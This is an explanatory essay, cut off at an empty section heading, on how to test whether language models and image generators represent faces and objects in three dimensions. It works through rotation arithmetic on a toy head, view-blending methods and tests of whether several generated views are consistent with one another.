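# Do language models represent faces and objects in three dimensions? How to test internal representations of viewpoint

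## What a three-dimensional representation of a face would be

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can draw as well as write, and image generators turn written descriptions into pictures that may pass for photographs. When asked for a face from the side, either kind of system will often produce a good profile, with one eye, a nose that sticks out past the cheek and an ear in about the right place. The system might hold some description of the head as a solid object and work out from it how the head looks from the side. But profiles are also common on coins and in portraits, so a system could learn what they look like without ever connecting them to a head that turns.

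Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, asks whether vision models in general build an internal description of the 3D scene or learn only regularities of the 2D image. The finished picture is consistent with both accounts. Ding describes the evidence so far as mixed.

In *Representing Visual Information*, an essay on vision research at MIT, Marr (1977) separated two levels at which one can understand a process that handles information. The first is what the process computes and why, and the second is the algorithm it uses. For example, several quite different algorithms can compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Similarly, a good profile of a face shows what a system produced on one occasion, but not which algorithm it used.

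### How a model makes a picture

Language models and image generators are both neural networks. A network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the layers compute while processing a particular input are the network's activations. What the network has learned about heads in general is in its weights. Since these don't change from one input to the next, any description of the particular head it is drawing has to be in its activations.

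A language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, selects one and adds it to the text. To draw, it writes in a format such as SVG, which describes a picture as shapes with coordinates. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic with a smiley face in this format. The face consists of four shapes on a canvas 100 units square: a yellow circle of radius 45 at the centre, two black circles of radius 5 at (35, 40) and (65, 40), and a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60) that sags in the middle to make the smile. Tarng and colleagues leave open how far the model has an internal picture before it starts to write.

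Models that draw by writing SVG code usually don't see the image it produces. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) proposes showing the model the partial canvas as it draws. The paper criticises the standard method for treating SVG as text separate from the image, and says this often leads models to overfit to particular coordinate patterns and struggle with unfamiliar inputs. If so, part of their skill at drawing in code comes from familiarity with typical coordinates.

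Most current image generators work by diffusion. The network starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the written description, until a picture remains. Many generators do this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network then expands into pixels. All the network's layers run at every step, and researchers usually call a repeated group of layers a block. Some older types of face generator turn a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a face in a single pass.

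SVG coordinates and pixels give only a position across and down the page, so neither output format has a coordinate for depth. If a model uses a third coordinate to produce the drawing, it does so inside the network or in the reasoning that some language models write before they answer.

### Two networks, one skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a picture can mislead about its origins. The paper uses very small networks that each draw a single image by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. One of these networks, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing parents from a set of 15. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same architecture to copy the skull, starting from random weights and making small corrections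 to them in the conventional way. The copied picture is effectively identical to the original.

These networks are small enough to show what each unit computes as a separate image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the image becomes symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers of patchwork images. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. In the bred network, this changed the skull in orderly ways, such as opening the mouth or closing one eye, but in the copy it produced meaningless distortion.

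Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights along random directions, to check whether the copy was just as orderly along combinations of units that nobody had inspected. The difference remained. These are toy networks, and a flat skull seen from the front has no depth to represent, so the experiment isn't evidence about whether large models represent heads in three dimensions. It does show that two networks can produce exactly the same image with very different internal structure, and that changing their weights reveals the difference.

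### Shape, viewpoint and the step that combines them

A three-dimensional representation of a head has three parts. The first is a code for the head's shape, which stays the same whichever way the head faces. The second is a separate code for viewpoint, the direction from which the picture shows the head. For heads, this is mainly the angle of turn about the vertical axis, with 0 degrees for the front and 90 for a profile. The third is a computation that produces the view from the shape and the viewpoint.

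A similar division is standard in computer vision. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book on how networks encode the world, describes the task of recovering a canonical 3D model of an object from one photograph, along with the exact camera pose from which it was taken. Shape and texture are intrinsic to the object, and the pose is extrinsic. Drawing reverses the task by producing an image from the object and pose.

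The combining step matters as much as the two codes, because a network can have a viewpoint code that does not control the view. Ding rendered scenes with two spheres on a checkered floor and could read the camera's direction from the activations of all eight vision models in the study. As the camera went around the scene, the activations moved around a circle, with one coordinate following the cosine of the camera's angle and another following the sine. This suits an angle better than a single number, which would have to jump from 360 back to 0. In one image generator, PixArt-α, Ding then changed this code during generation. The objects changed, but the viewpoint did not turn. Being able to read the angle from a network's activations is therefore evidence for only one of the three parts, the viewpoint code.

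### Views, surfaces and objects

The main alternative to a three-dimensional representation is a view-based one, which consists of a set of flat appearances, perhaps linked to one another, with no single underlying shape. Marr and Nishihara (1977), in *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes*, distinguished the two by their coordinates. A viewer-centred description gives locations relative to the observer, while an object-centred description gives them relative to the object itself, so the tip of the nose stays the same distance in front of the middle of the head wherever the observer stands.

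Viewer-centred descriptions are easier to get from an image, but Marr and Nishihara point out that a system relying on them must treat distinct views of an object essentially as distinct objects. Their example is a hand, which has a great many appearances even with the fingers held still. Telling left hands from right ones by appearance alone would probably mean handling each appearance as its own case. An object-centred system ideally needs one description for all of them, though it must do more computation to find and use that description. The choice is therefore partly between using more memory and doing more computation. Marr and Nishihara also allow that views can be enough for undemanding purposes. For example, a squirrel that only has to tell trees from other things can rely on what a vertical trunk looks like from the ground. Testing is needed to determine whether views are also enough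 for faces in a network trained on an enormous number of pictures of them.

A description can include depth and still depend on the viewer's position. Marr described three stages in going from an image to an object. The primal sketch records changes of brightness and the flat geometry of the image. The 2½-D sketch records the depth and orientation of the visible surfaces relative to the viewer. Only the 3-D model describes the object's structure in coordinates fixed to the object. A depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to the visible surface at each pixel, belongs with the 2½-D sketch because it leaves out the back of the head and its numbers change whenever the head turns.

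Marr argued for object-centred descriptions on the grounds that they would make it efficient to recognise objects from images. His vocabulary is also useful for describing a network trained to draw, but his argument is not evidence that such a network has learned object-centred descriptions.

### Turning a toy head

A few points are enough to show what the combining step has to do. Put the origin at the centre of the head, with x running to the viewer's right, y running up and z pointing at the viewer. When the head turns by an angle t about the vertical axis, a point at (x, y, z) moves to

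x' = x cos t + z sin t

z' = −x sin t + z cos t

and y stays as it was. To make a picture, plot x' and y and use z' only to decide what is in front. (A real camera also shrinks distant things, which adds a division by distance and changes nothing essential here.)

Suppose a head consists of a nose tip at (0, 0, 1.2) and two eyes at (−0.35, 0.3, 0.85) and (0.35, 0.3, 0.85). The nose is on the midline, and the eyes are a little higher and further back.

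| Turn | Nose tip (x', z') | Eye that starts on the left (x', z') | Eye that starts on the right (x', z') |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0, 1.2 | −0.35, 0.85 | 0.35, 0.85 |
| 45° | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.35, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.35 |
| 90° | 1.2, 0 | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.85, −0.35 |

At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so x' equals the old z, and depth in the front view becomes width. The nose is at 1.2, the furthest point to the right. Both eyes are at 0.85 and at the same height, with one 0.7 units behind the other. Because near things hide far ones, these positions explain why a profile shows one eye, without a separate rule about profiles.

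At 45 degrees, the gap between the eyes on the page shrinks from 0.7 to about 0.5, and the tip of the nose sits directly below the far eye. The nine coordinates fix this position. The nose projects 0.35 units beyond the eyes, which determines both where its tip appears at 45 degrees and how long it looks in profile, so an artist who lengthens the nose in one view has to change the other. If a network had learned flat views separately, the nose could change in one view without changing in the other.

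The toy head also shows how a depth map differs from a three-dimensional representation. Suppose the camera is 10 units from the centre of the head and distance is measured along the line of sight. From the front, the nose is at 8.8 and both eyes are at 9.15. In profile, the nose is at 10, the near eye is at 9.65, and the far eye has no entry because it is hidden. Every distance has changed, but the nine coordinates in the head's own frame stay the same. A generator could therefore compute perfect depth for each picture without representing a head that persists from one picture to the next.

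### What it would look like inside a network

A network could represent a head in three dimensions without containing a wire-frame mesh of it. Marr and Nishihara illustrate their argument with pipe-cleaner animals, which are recognisable from the arrangement and relative sizes of a few sticks, and they note that a description of shape does not have to reproduce the surface. Three points were enough for the toy head above. A network's representation might be equally sparse or much richer, and in either case the numbers could be spread over many activations that are also used for other things. The network also doesn't have to compute a sine, as long as its arithmetic has the same effect as the formula over the relevant range of angles.

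Designers do not have to build such structure in, either. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) studied networks that learn from sets of images taken from different places in a scene and predict properties such as camera location and depth. With no built-in assumptions about objects and no training on the test itself, these networks matched human accuracy at inferring 3D shape. The result shows that ordinary networks can acquire this kind of ability, but it is weaker evidence about language models, which have no comparable training target that rewards them for working out where a camera was.

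The claim that the code exists can be refuted even if the code may take almost any form, because each of the three parts has testable consequences. The shape code should stay the same when the head turns, the viewpoint code should mean the same thing for different heads, and a change to either should alter the picture as the geometry requires.

### What hangs on the answer

The difference matters in practice for unfamiliar objects. Suppose the toy head has a horn whose tip is at (0, 0.8, 1.5). The formula puts the tip at x' = 1.5 in profile, well beyond the nose, and works equally well at 20 degrees or 70. A system with the three parts can therefore work out these views of a horned head even if it has never encountered one, whereas a system with a store of views is limited to the horns and profiles it has encountered. Marr and Nishihara gave recognition from unfamiliar vantage points as the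 main advantage of an object-centred description. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), which tests language models on mazes, applies a similar standard that a genuine spatial model should handle configurations it has not seen and do equally well when the same maze is presented in a different format. Kumar and colleagues also expect disorderly internal structure to cause failures in unfamiliar cases, where training examples are sparse.

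It is hard to know which views are unfamiliar to a model. Ding tested whether a readout of camera direction still worked at new camera positions, and notes that these positions were new to the readout but that the models' training data may well have included similar views. A correct profile of an ordinary face is therefore weak evidence of a three-dimensional representation in a model trained on a large part of the internet. A correct view of a strange object from an unusual angle is better evidence, and several such views that are all consistent with one object are better still.

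Failures are also ambiguous. A language model that puts the nose in the wrong place may have no three-dimensional representation of a head, or it may have an adequate one but make mistakes when converting it into a long string of coordinates without seeing the result.

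## Ways to produce a side view without three-dimensional structure

A correct profile is as hard to interpret as a failed one, because a system could produce it by copying a remembered profile, swapping in a set of side-view parts, blending views it already has, reasoning in words, working through the trigonometry in writing, or using other software to compute the projection. These methods require different resources and fail on different inputs, so a test should be built around the inputs where they fail.

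### Remembered profiles and lists of parts

The simplest way for a network to produce a side view is to recall a learned pattern. Profiles are so common that a network could learn a typical one as a flat outline of a forehead, nose, lips and chin, with one eye set back from the bridge of the nose. When a prompt requests a side view, the network would reproduce this pattern and add any other requested details, such as a beard or red hair. In SVG, the pattern would be a familiar sequence of coordinates.

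Recalling a side view doesn't require linking the front of a head to its side, so the system draws the same nose for everyone unless the request describes the nose in words. A system that remembers only profiles and three-quarter views has no view for 70 degrees and would have to use one of those two. If asked for a head at every 10 degrees from 0 to 90, it should produce nearly the same picture for several steps and then a very different one.

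A more flexible system could treat "profile" as a label that selects which parts to draw: one eye instead of two, a nose that sticks out from the outline, half a mouth, and an ear near the middle of the head. Because the parts are separate, it can handle combinations it has never encountered, such as a profile with a monocle and a top hat. It fails on parts that have no side version. For example, it might draw a forehead horn at the top of the head, where the horn appears from the front, because the list of parts doesn't include how far forward the tip should be.

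Kumar and colleagues give an example of knowledge about parts that seems tied to one category. In early 2025 they asked the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and it succeeded every time. When they changed "man" to "ape", it failed in all three of the pictures they show, each time in a different way. These are only a few images from an old model, but they illustrate the kind of failure to expect from such knowledge.

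### Blending two views

Blending needs more care than the other methods because it gives exactly the right answer for some objects. In *Recognition by Linear Combinations of Models*, Ullman and Basri (1991) proposed it as a way for computers to recognise solid objects from flat pictures. They proved that when an object turns about a vertical axis, each point's position in a new view can be found by blending its positions in two earlier views, with the same weights for every point.

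Take a front view and a view at 30 degrees, and suppose the system knows which points in one match which points in the other. Call a point's horizontal positions x0 and x30. The rotation formula for the toy head gives

x30 = x0 cos 30° + z sin 30°

where z is the point's depth in the front view. Solving for the depth gives

z = (x30 − x0 cos 30°) / sin 30°

At any other angle t, the point is at x0 cos t + z sin t. Substituting for z,

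x(t) = a x0 + b x30

with b = sin t / sin 30° and a = cos t − sin t cot 30°. The depth has dropped out of the formula. The weights a and b depend only on the angle, so they are the same for every point on every object, and the vertical positions don't change at all. For a profile, a is −1.732 and b is 2.

| Point on the toy head | x at 0° | x at 30° | −1.732 × first + 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
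| Nose tip | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Eye that starts on the left | −0.35 | 0.122 | 0.85 |
| Eye that starts on the right | 0.35 | 0.728 | 0.85 |

These positions are the same as those from rotating the head in three dimensions. Ullman and Basri point out that the new view doesn't have to lie between the old ones, and here it is 60 degrees beyond them.

However, the weights for two stored views 30 degrees apart must satisfy a² + b² + 2ab cos 30° = 1, or the mixture shows a head of the wrong width. For views separated by a different angle, that angle replaces the 30. The most obvious mixture, an equal average of the front view and the profile, does not meet this condition. It puts the tip of the toy nose at 0.6, when at 45 degrees it should be at 0.85, and every other horizontal position shrinks by the same 29 per cent. A network that averaged familiar views would therefore draw a head that narrowed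 as it turned and then widened again, which is easy to check for.

Even correct weights can magnify small errors. If the system misplaces a point by 0.01 in the 30-degree view, the point will be off by 0.02 in the profile. If the second view were only 5 degrees from the front, the weights would be about −11.4 and 11.5, and the same error would move the point by more than 0.1. For views between the two stored ones, the weights are small (both are about 0.52 at 15 degrees), and errors shrink.

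Ullman and Basri tried the method on photographs of two cars, a Volkswagen and a Saab. They stored three pictures of each, spanning 60 degrees, and kept only the edges that appeared in all three. The blends matched real photographs closely over the whole range, and neither car's blends fitted the other car. The formula ignores perspective, but with the camera four object-lengths away, the error stayed below 3 per cent for turns of up to 45 degrees.

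### Surfaces that the stored views don't show

The derivation assumes that the same points are visible in every view, which is far from true of heads. The toy head hides a mark behind its ear, at (−0.6, 0, −0.7), from the front and, if the head is roughly round, at 30 degrees as well. In profile the mark is visible at x' = −0.7, but there is no x0 or x30 from which to compute that position. Such points are common because depth in the front view becomes width in the profile, so the back half of a profile consists almost entirely of surface that a front view hides.

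Conversely, blending keeps points that should disappear. At 75 degrees, the blend puts the toy head's eyes at 0.73 and 0.91. On a real face, the bridge of the nose would cover most or all of the far eye. The blend gives two positions but doesn't indicate which point is in front, so a system that only blended would draw both eyes on the same side of the face.

Ullman and Basri's remedy is to store several models of an object, each covering a range of directions from which the same points are visible. The outline of a smooth surface, such as a cheek, consists of different points at each angle, so for these surfaces they use an approximation that needs three pictures for rotation about one axis and five for rotation in general. Representing a whole head this way would require a collection of blended patches and a way to select the right one.

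### Turning a face from a single picture

The blending described so far needs two views of the same head. Vetter and Poggio (1997), in *Linear Object Classes and Image Synthesis From a Single Example Image*, start from one view, taking the missing information from other people's faces.

One method describes a new face as a weighted mixture of example faces in the same pose. It then mixes pictures of the same people in a second pose, using the same weights, to produce the new face in that pose. This works because rotation is a linear operation. If one solid shape is a weighted sum of others, then the rotated shape is the same weighted sum of the rotated others, and the same is true of their flat projections. The method never computes depth, and it doesn't have to match points between the two poses.

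The first picture must contain enough information to fix the weights. Vetter and Poggio illustrate this with boxes. A box has three dimensions, so three example boxes can be combined to make any other. But a picture of a box taken exactly from the front shows only a rectangle and doesn't show the box's depth.

Faces raise the same problem. Suppose one example head has eyes at ±0.35 and a nose that reaches 1.2, and another has eyes at ±0.45 and a nose that reaches 1.4, with everything else equal. For a new head with eyes at ±0.40, the method weights each example by one half and predicts a nose that reaches 1.3. It predicts 1.3 even if the real nose reaches 1.2, because from straight ahead the tip is at x = 0 whatever the nose's length. In a real photograph, shading may partly indicate the length. Otherwise, the side view is a guess based on how nose length and eye spacing are correlated in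 the examples.

Vetter and Poggio tested the method on 50 faces, each photographed at 0 and 22.5 degrees. They treated each face in turn as new and used the other 49 as examples. The method used one set of weights for shape, meaning how far each pixel had moved relative to a reference face, and another for brightness. The results were imperfect, but even the worst looked like human faces with some of the right person's characteristics. Much of the error was already present when the method reconstructed the original view from the 49 examples, so it was partly due to the small number of faces. They speculated that about a hundred faces might be enough to construct a wide variety of others.

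They did not expect more examples to reproduce individual marks such as moles and wrinkles. A mixture can contain a mole only if some example has one in the right place, so covering every mark would take an almost infinite number of faces. They suggested matching points across the two poses after all and carrying the skin texture over directly. A mark on one cheek is therefore a good test for this kind of blending, because a system that has learned how faces in general look from the side may turn the face convincingly but lose the mark.

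### Whether blending is geometry under another name

One might object that blending shouldn't count as an alternative to three-dimensional structure, because a system that blends views into a profile is computing depth, even if no part of it is labeled as depth. When the views are 30 degrees apart, the formula for depth is z = 2 x30 − 1.732 x0, and the same weights produce the profile.

If the system doesn't know the angle between its two views, x30 still mixes width and depth in fixed proportions, so it works as a depth coordinate along a slanted axis. Ullman and Basri acknowledge that two matched views determine an object's structure up to an affine distortion (a uniform stretch or slant), and that three views determine it fully if the object is rigid. They stress only that their method doesn't need to compute this structure.

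The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't follow that every system that blends has a three-dimensional representation. That depends on whether the system reuses one shape code across angles. If it keeps a single pair of lists, x0 and x30, and produces every view from them by changing a and b, then the lists are a shape code, the angle is a viewpoint code, and the mixture is the combining step. The slanted coordinates don't disqualify it. But if it keeps one pair of lists for views near the front and an unrelated pair for views near the profile, it has two shape codes that happen to agree.

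Changing the shape can distinguish a single pair of lists from separate pairs for different ranges of angles. Lengthening the toy nose from 1.2 to 1.4 moves its tip in the 30-degree view from 0.6 to 0.7. With a single pair, the tip also has to move from 0.85 to 0.99 at 45 degrees and from 1.2 to 1.4 in profile. Separate pairs allow the views in one range of angles to change without changing those in the other.

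*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between unified and "monstrous" theories. The parts of a unified theory support one another, so evidence for one is evidence for the rest. A monstrous theory is a string of separate claims, each supported only by its own data. Similarly, a long nose in profile is evidence about the view at 45 degrees if the model has a single shape code for the face, but not if it stores each view separately.

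Vetter and Poggio's method falls in between. They note that the weights describing a face stay the same when the face turns, as they should in a shape code. But the method can show the face only in poses for which it has a separate set of example pictures. It could therefore pass a test of whether identity survives a turn, yet be unable to produce a view at 70 degrees if it had no examples at that angle.

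### The same dispute about human vision

Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people. Irving Biederman proposed that the brain describes objects as arrangements of simple volumes, such as bricks, cylinders and cones. A mug is a cylinder with a curved handle, and that description holds from nearly every direction that shows both parts. If he is right, people should find the mug about equally easy to recognise from all of those directions.

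Heinrich Bülthoff, Shimon Edelman and Michael Tarr defended the view-based position, which holds that people store particular views of an object and become slower or less accurate at recognizing it as a new view gets further from the stored ones. Bülthoff and Edelman tested this with unfamiliar objects that looked like bent paper clips. People did best on views that lay between the ones they had studied, worse on views beyond them, and worst when the object turned about a different axis.

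Those results are evidence against exact blending as well as against a full solid model, because the two-view formula works as well beyond the stored views as between them, at least when the points are accurate. A cruder method, which judges a new picture by how close it is to each stored one, fits the results better but needs many more stored views. In a companion paper on blending, Basri and Ullman estimated that such a method would need about sixty views to cover a wire object with no hidden parts, compared with three for linear blending.

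Biederman's side replied that paper clips are a poor test because they all consist of the same kind of part, so describing their parts doesn't distinguish them. On this account, people may recognize objects by their structure when the parts are distinctive and by stored views otherwise.

The argument about paper clips also matters for testing networks. If a network stores views, its errors should grow with distance from the common views. But a network with a single shape code could make the same errors if its training data included little of the back of the head and it learned that part of the shape badly. Checking whether the wrong views are consistent with one another is more informative, because a single mistaken shape should produce the same mistake from every side.

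### Networks that don't reuse what they have learned

Kumar and colleagues suspect that trained networks often fail to reuse one code. Their comparison of the bred skull network with its trained copy led them to the *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis. In a fractured representation, the network uses several mechanisms where one would do, such as a separate one for each half of a symmetric face. In an entangled representation, things that should be independent interfere, so changing someone's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. A network could therefore draw noses perfectly from the front and in profile while using a separate mechanism for each view.

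The most direct evidence came from the images of what each unit computes, and the sweeps, in which single weights were varied, supported it. The sweeps in the paper were chosen to show both networks at their best while staying representative. That selection could flatter the networks, but the complete set was published for anyone to check.

A more serious objection concerns the amount of training data. Training a network to draw a single skull does little to make it learn that skulls in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might do so, but leave the experiment to others. They also give an example in which more training did seem to help. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. Either GPT-4 has one procedure for adding, or it has several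 that now cover more cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. The same doubt applies to image generators trained on huge numbers of faces.

In a follow-up study, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the internal difference has consequences. They retrained the bred networks and conventionally trained copies, each on only part of its picture. For the skull, they trained on the region around the mouth until the mouth opened, then until it closed, and repeated this for 30 cycles. The rest of the face stayed intact in the bred network but gradually decayed in the copy.

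Several controls suggest that internal organisation explains the difference. Adding spare units to the bred networks, which training could use to build new, unrelated mechanisms, made them forget more. Training a new network to treat the left and right halves of a butterfly alike reduced forgetting by 47 per cent, whereas imposing the wrong symmetry increased it. But both kinds of network forgot badly when Lehman and Stanley painted an X on one side of the skull, a change that doesn't fit the bred network's organisation.

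The disorder doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of conventional training. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for activations that compress well. The resulting network drew nearly the same butterfly as one trained without the reward, but its units matched the butterfly's regularities more closely. The reward also helped on a task with right and wrong answers, division modulo 97, which a small language-model-style network learned in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

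Lehman and Stanley took part in all three studies, and the pictures in them are flat images from tiny networks. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) is more optimistic about the transformer, the design behind most language models. It argues that when the world consists of independent parts, transformers represent the parts separately, partly because this saves a lot of space. For example, tracking every combination of 100 head shapes and 36 angles takes 3,600 dimensions, while tracking shape and angle separately takes 99 + 35 = 134. The direction a head faces has little to do with its shape, so a network would have a reason to keep the two separate. That would provide separate codes for shape and viewpoint, but not the computation that combines them into a picture.

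### Reasoning in words

The remaining methods depend partly on text that a model writes before or during the drawing. A model may have learned from drawing manuals that a profile shows one eye, that the nose projects beyond the lips, and that the ear sits behind the middle of the head, roughly level with the space between the brow and the tip of the nose. It can list these facts and then turn them into coordinates. This requires verbal knowledge and a sense of where things go on the page, but not a three-dimensional representation of a head. Words convey order and rough proportion much better than the exact curve of a particular nose.

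In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) tested how well language models follow instructions that seem to require a mental picture. In one item, the reader has to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom, which makes an umbrella. Twelve of the 60 items came from a 1989 study by Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah. McCarty and Morales invented the other 48 so that models could not have encountered them in training. A hundred people did the same task from audio recordings, without drawing. Raters judged on a five-point scale how well each answer described the intended figure, and McCarty and Morales's own ratings made up half of the score.

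| Who did the task | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| People | 2.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| GPT-5, medium | 2.97 |
| GPT-5, low | 2.53 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 2.04 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |

The most useful result here is that GPT-5's score drops as it reasons less. This suggests that the model solves much of the task in its written reasoning and not in a single pass through the network. McCarty and Morales consider three explanations: purely verbal reasoning, verbal reasoning that draws on information from training images, and internal pictures. They favour the verbal explanations, partly because making images didn't help o3. That is weak evidence against internal pictures, since the images came from a separate generator that makes its own mistakes. McCarty and Morales also suggest that models might track spatial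 relations without sentences or pictures, in a form closer to a set of coordinates.

One of the human participants reported having no mental imagery and got the fifth-highest score of the hundred. So even a person's success on such a task doesn't establish that they used a mental picture to solve it.

All the rotations in this experiment are in the plane of the page. Rotating a D this way leaves all its strokes visible, whereas turning a head to the side hides some features and reveals others. The results make it plausible that a model could produce a side view by reasoning in words, but they don't show that it can work out in words what a turn in depth would hide.

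### Written trigonometry and outside renderers

A model that reasons in writing could also calculate the side view in its text. It would list three coordinates each for the nose, eyes and chin, apply the rotation formula, drop the depth coordinate and write the result as SVG. The picture would be correct for any angle, and the method would also work for an added feature such as a horn. The three-dimensional structure would be in the text. The network would have to supply plausible depths and do the arithmetic, but its activations may contain no representation of a head beyond a few remembered proportions.

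This method tends to produce errors between the listed points, because ten points don't determine the outline of a cheek. The model must also take the extra step of comparing depths and leaving out whatever is behind something else. Removing the written steps should reduce its accuracy much more than it would for a model that turns the head internally.

A model can avoid even the arithmetic by writing a program. It might place a sphere for the skull, a cone for the nose and two small spheres for the eyes, then set a camera to one side and let graphics software produce the view. The software handles projection and hidden surfaces correctly. The model needs to know how the parts of a head are arranged in space, which is knowledge of shape, but it doesn't need to know what the head looks like from any viewpoint. Its mistakes would be in the geometry it specified, such as a nose that is too short,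 and they would be consistent from every side.

A tester who looks only at the pictures could therefore credit the network with projection that the renderer did. Asking for plain SVG helps, but an SVG file can contain a script that does the projection when someone opens it, so the tester also has to read the code.

### What each route predicts

Three requests distinguish most of the routes: an unfamiliar object such as a horned head, an angle that few pictures show, and a mark on one cheek. On the toy head, a mark at (−0.5, −0.2, 0.6) is on the viewer's left. When the head turns until the nose points right, the mark is on the near side at x' = 0.6. When the head turns until the nose points left, the mark is on the far side and should be hidden. A system that makes its left-facing profile by flipping the right-facing one will wrongly show the mark.

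A model would produce correct pictures whether it used an external renderer, wrote out all the trigonometry, or relied on a three-dimensional representation inside the network. To tell these methods apart, a tester has to restrict what the model can write or run, or examine its activations.

| Route | Horned head | Head at 70° | Mark on one cheek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a stock profile | Horn missing or in a standard place | Looks like the nearest familiar view | Missing, or in both profiles |
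| "Profile" label that selects parts | Familiar parts right, horn misplaced | Jumps from one set of parts to another | Right only if the label separates left from right |
| Blending two views of the same head | Right where both views show the same points; impossible from a description alone | Accurate between the stored views, less so beyond them | Right place, but fails to vanish |
| Blending example faces | Horn lost unless the examples have horns | Possible only with examples at 70° | Faint or lost |
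| Reasoning in words | Right arrangement, wrong distances | Hard to tell from 60° or 80° | Probably the right side, rough position |
| Written trigonometry | Right at the listed points | Right at the listed points | Right, if the model compares depths |
| Outside renderer | As good as the shape in the program | Right | Right, and vanishes when it should |
| Three-dimensional representation in the network | One horn that fits every view | Changes smoothly with angle | Right, and vanishes when it should |

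## Testing the output: do separate views fit one object?

A tester who can see only the pictures can still learn a lot by asking for several views of the same object and checking whether they agree. This works because the depth of each part in one picture determines its sideways position in the others.

### Requests that a stock picture can't satisfy

The simplest test is whether the mark on one cheek is visible in one profile and hidden in the other. A system could pass this with a rule about left and right, so the views in between are more informative. When the toy head's nose swings left by an angle t, the depth of the mark at (−0.5, −0.2, 0.6) becomes 0.6 cos t − 0.5 sin t. On a roughly round head, the mark moves towards the outline of the face and disappears when this depth reaches zero, at about 50 degrees. A rule that only covers profiles doesn't predict this angle.

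Angles that few pictures show make a second test. The correct horizontal positions, with the nose turning to the right, are:

| Turn | Near eye | Nose tip | Far eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35° | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 45° | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 70° | 0.68 | 1.13 | 0.92 |

When the head is turned 35 degrees, the nose is still between the eyes. At 70 degrees it has passed both, and on a real face its bridge would hide most of the far eye. A system that used one three-quarter view for every angle would put the nose under the far eye each time. Drawing the head at 40 degrees instead of 35 is a much smaller mistake, so the order of the features matters more than the exact angle.

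The third test uses an invented object with no symmetry and no familiar profile. One example is a cube with a peg on the front, a ring on the face to the viewer's right, and a flag on the top corner at the back left. Seen from the right-hand side, the ring faces the viewer, the peg sticks out to the left, and the flag is at the far right-hand corner. A model that mirrors a picture or recalls a similar object will put at least one of these parts in the wrong place.

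### Fitting one head to every drawing

The fourth test measures how inconsistent the views are. The tester marks the same landmarks in every drawing, then looks for one set of 3D positions and one camera per drawing that reproduce the marks as closely as possible. The remaining distance between the marks and their reproduced positions is the leftover error.

Take three drawings of the toy head, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. If all three are correct, the nose is at 0, 0.85 and 1.2, the eye that starts on the left is at −0.35, 0.35 and 0.85, and the leftover error is zero. Now suppose that the middle drawing has the nose at 0.60, which is what an even average of the front view and the profile would give, while both eyes are right. No single nose fits 0, 0.60 and 1.2 at those three angles. The best compromise spreads the mistake over all three drawings:

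| Drawing | Nose as drawn | Nose in the best fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 45° | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 90° | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.09 |

The eyes still fit exactly. Over the nine horizontal positions (three landmarks in three drawings), the root-mean-square error rises from 0 to 0.059.

A different viewing angle does not fully explain the mismatch. Turning the head 30 degrees would put the nose at 0.60, but it would also put the eyes at 0.12 and 0.73, and the drawing has them at 0.35 and 0.85. Fitting the angles as well as the shape gives about 37 degrees for the middle drawing and 86 for the profile, but only reduces the error to 0.043.

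This test needs at least three drawings. With only two, some choice of depths will explain any horizontal positions, so the only check left is that each landmark stays at the same height. Three landmarks in three drawings give nine horizontal measurements against eight unknowns (two coordinates per landmark and two angles), which leaves only one measurement to check the fit. If the drawings may also slide sideways on the page, the test needs a fourth landmark. Ten landmarks in four drawings would be much safer.

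Researchers use versions of this test on image generators. *Pippo* (2025) presents a system that produces many views of a person from one photograph. To test it, the paper finds matching landmarks in the generated views, computes their 3D positions, projects them back into each image and measures their distance from the detected landmarks. It runs the same procedure on real photographs to find out how much of the error comes from the landmark detector. *MVGBench* (2025) fits one 3D model to half of the views and another to the rest, then compares the two models. Neither measure penalises a generator for inventing a plausible back of the head that differs from the real one. *MEt3R* (2025) needs no camera positions. It estimates 3D points from a pair of images, projects the features of one image into the other view and checks whether they match.

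A low leftover error doesn't show that the views are the requested ones. A model that returned the same front view three times would have zero error, because three identical pictures fit one object seen from the same camera position. So the tester also has to compare the recovered angles with the requested ones.

### Bent perspective and heads with several faces

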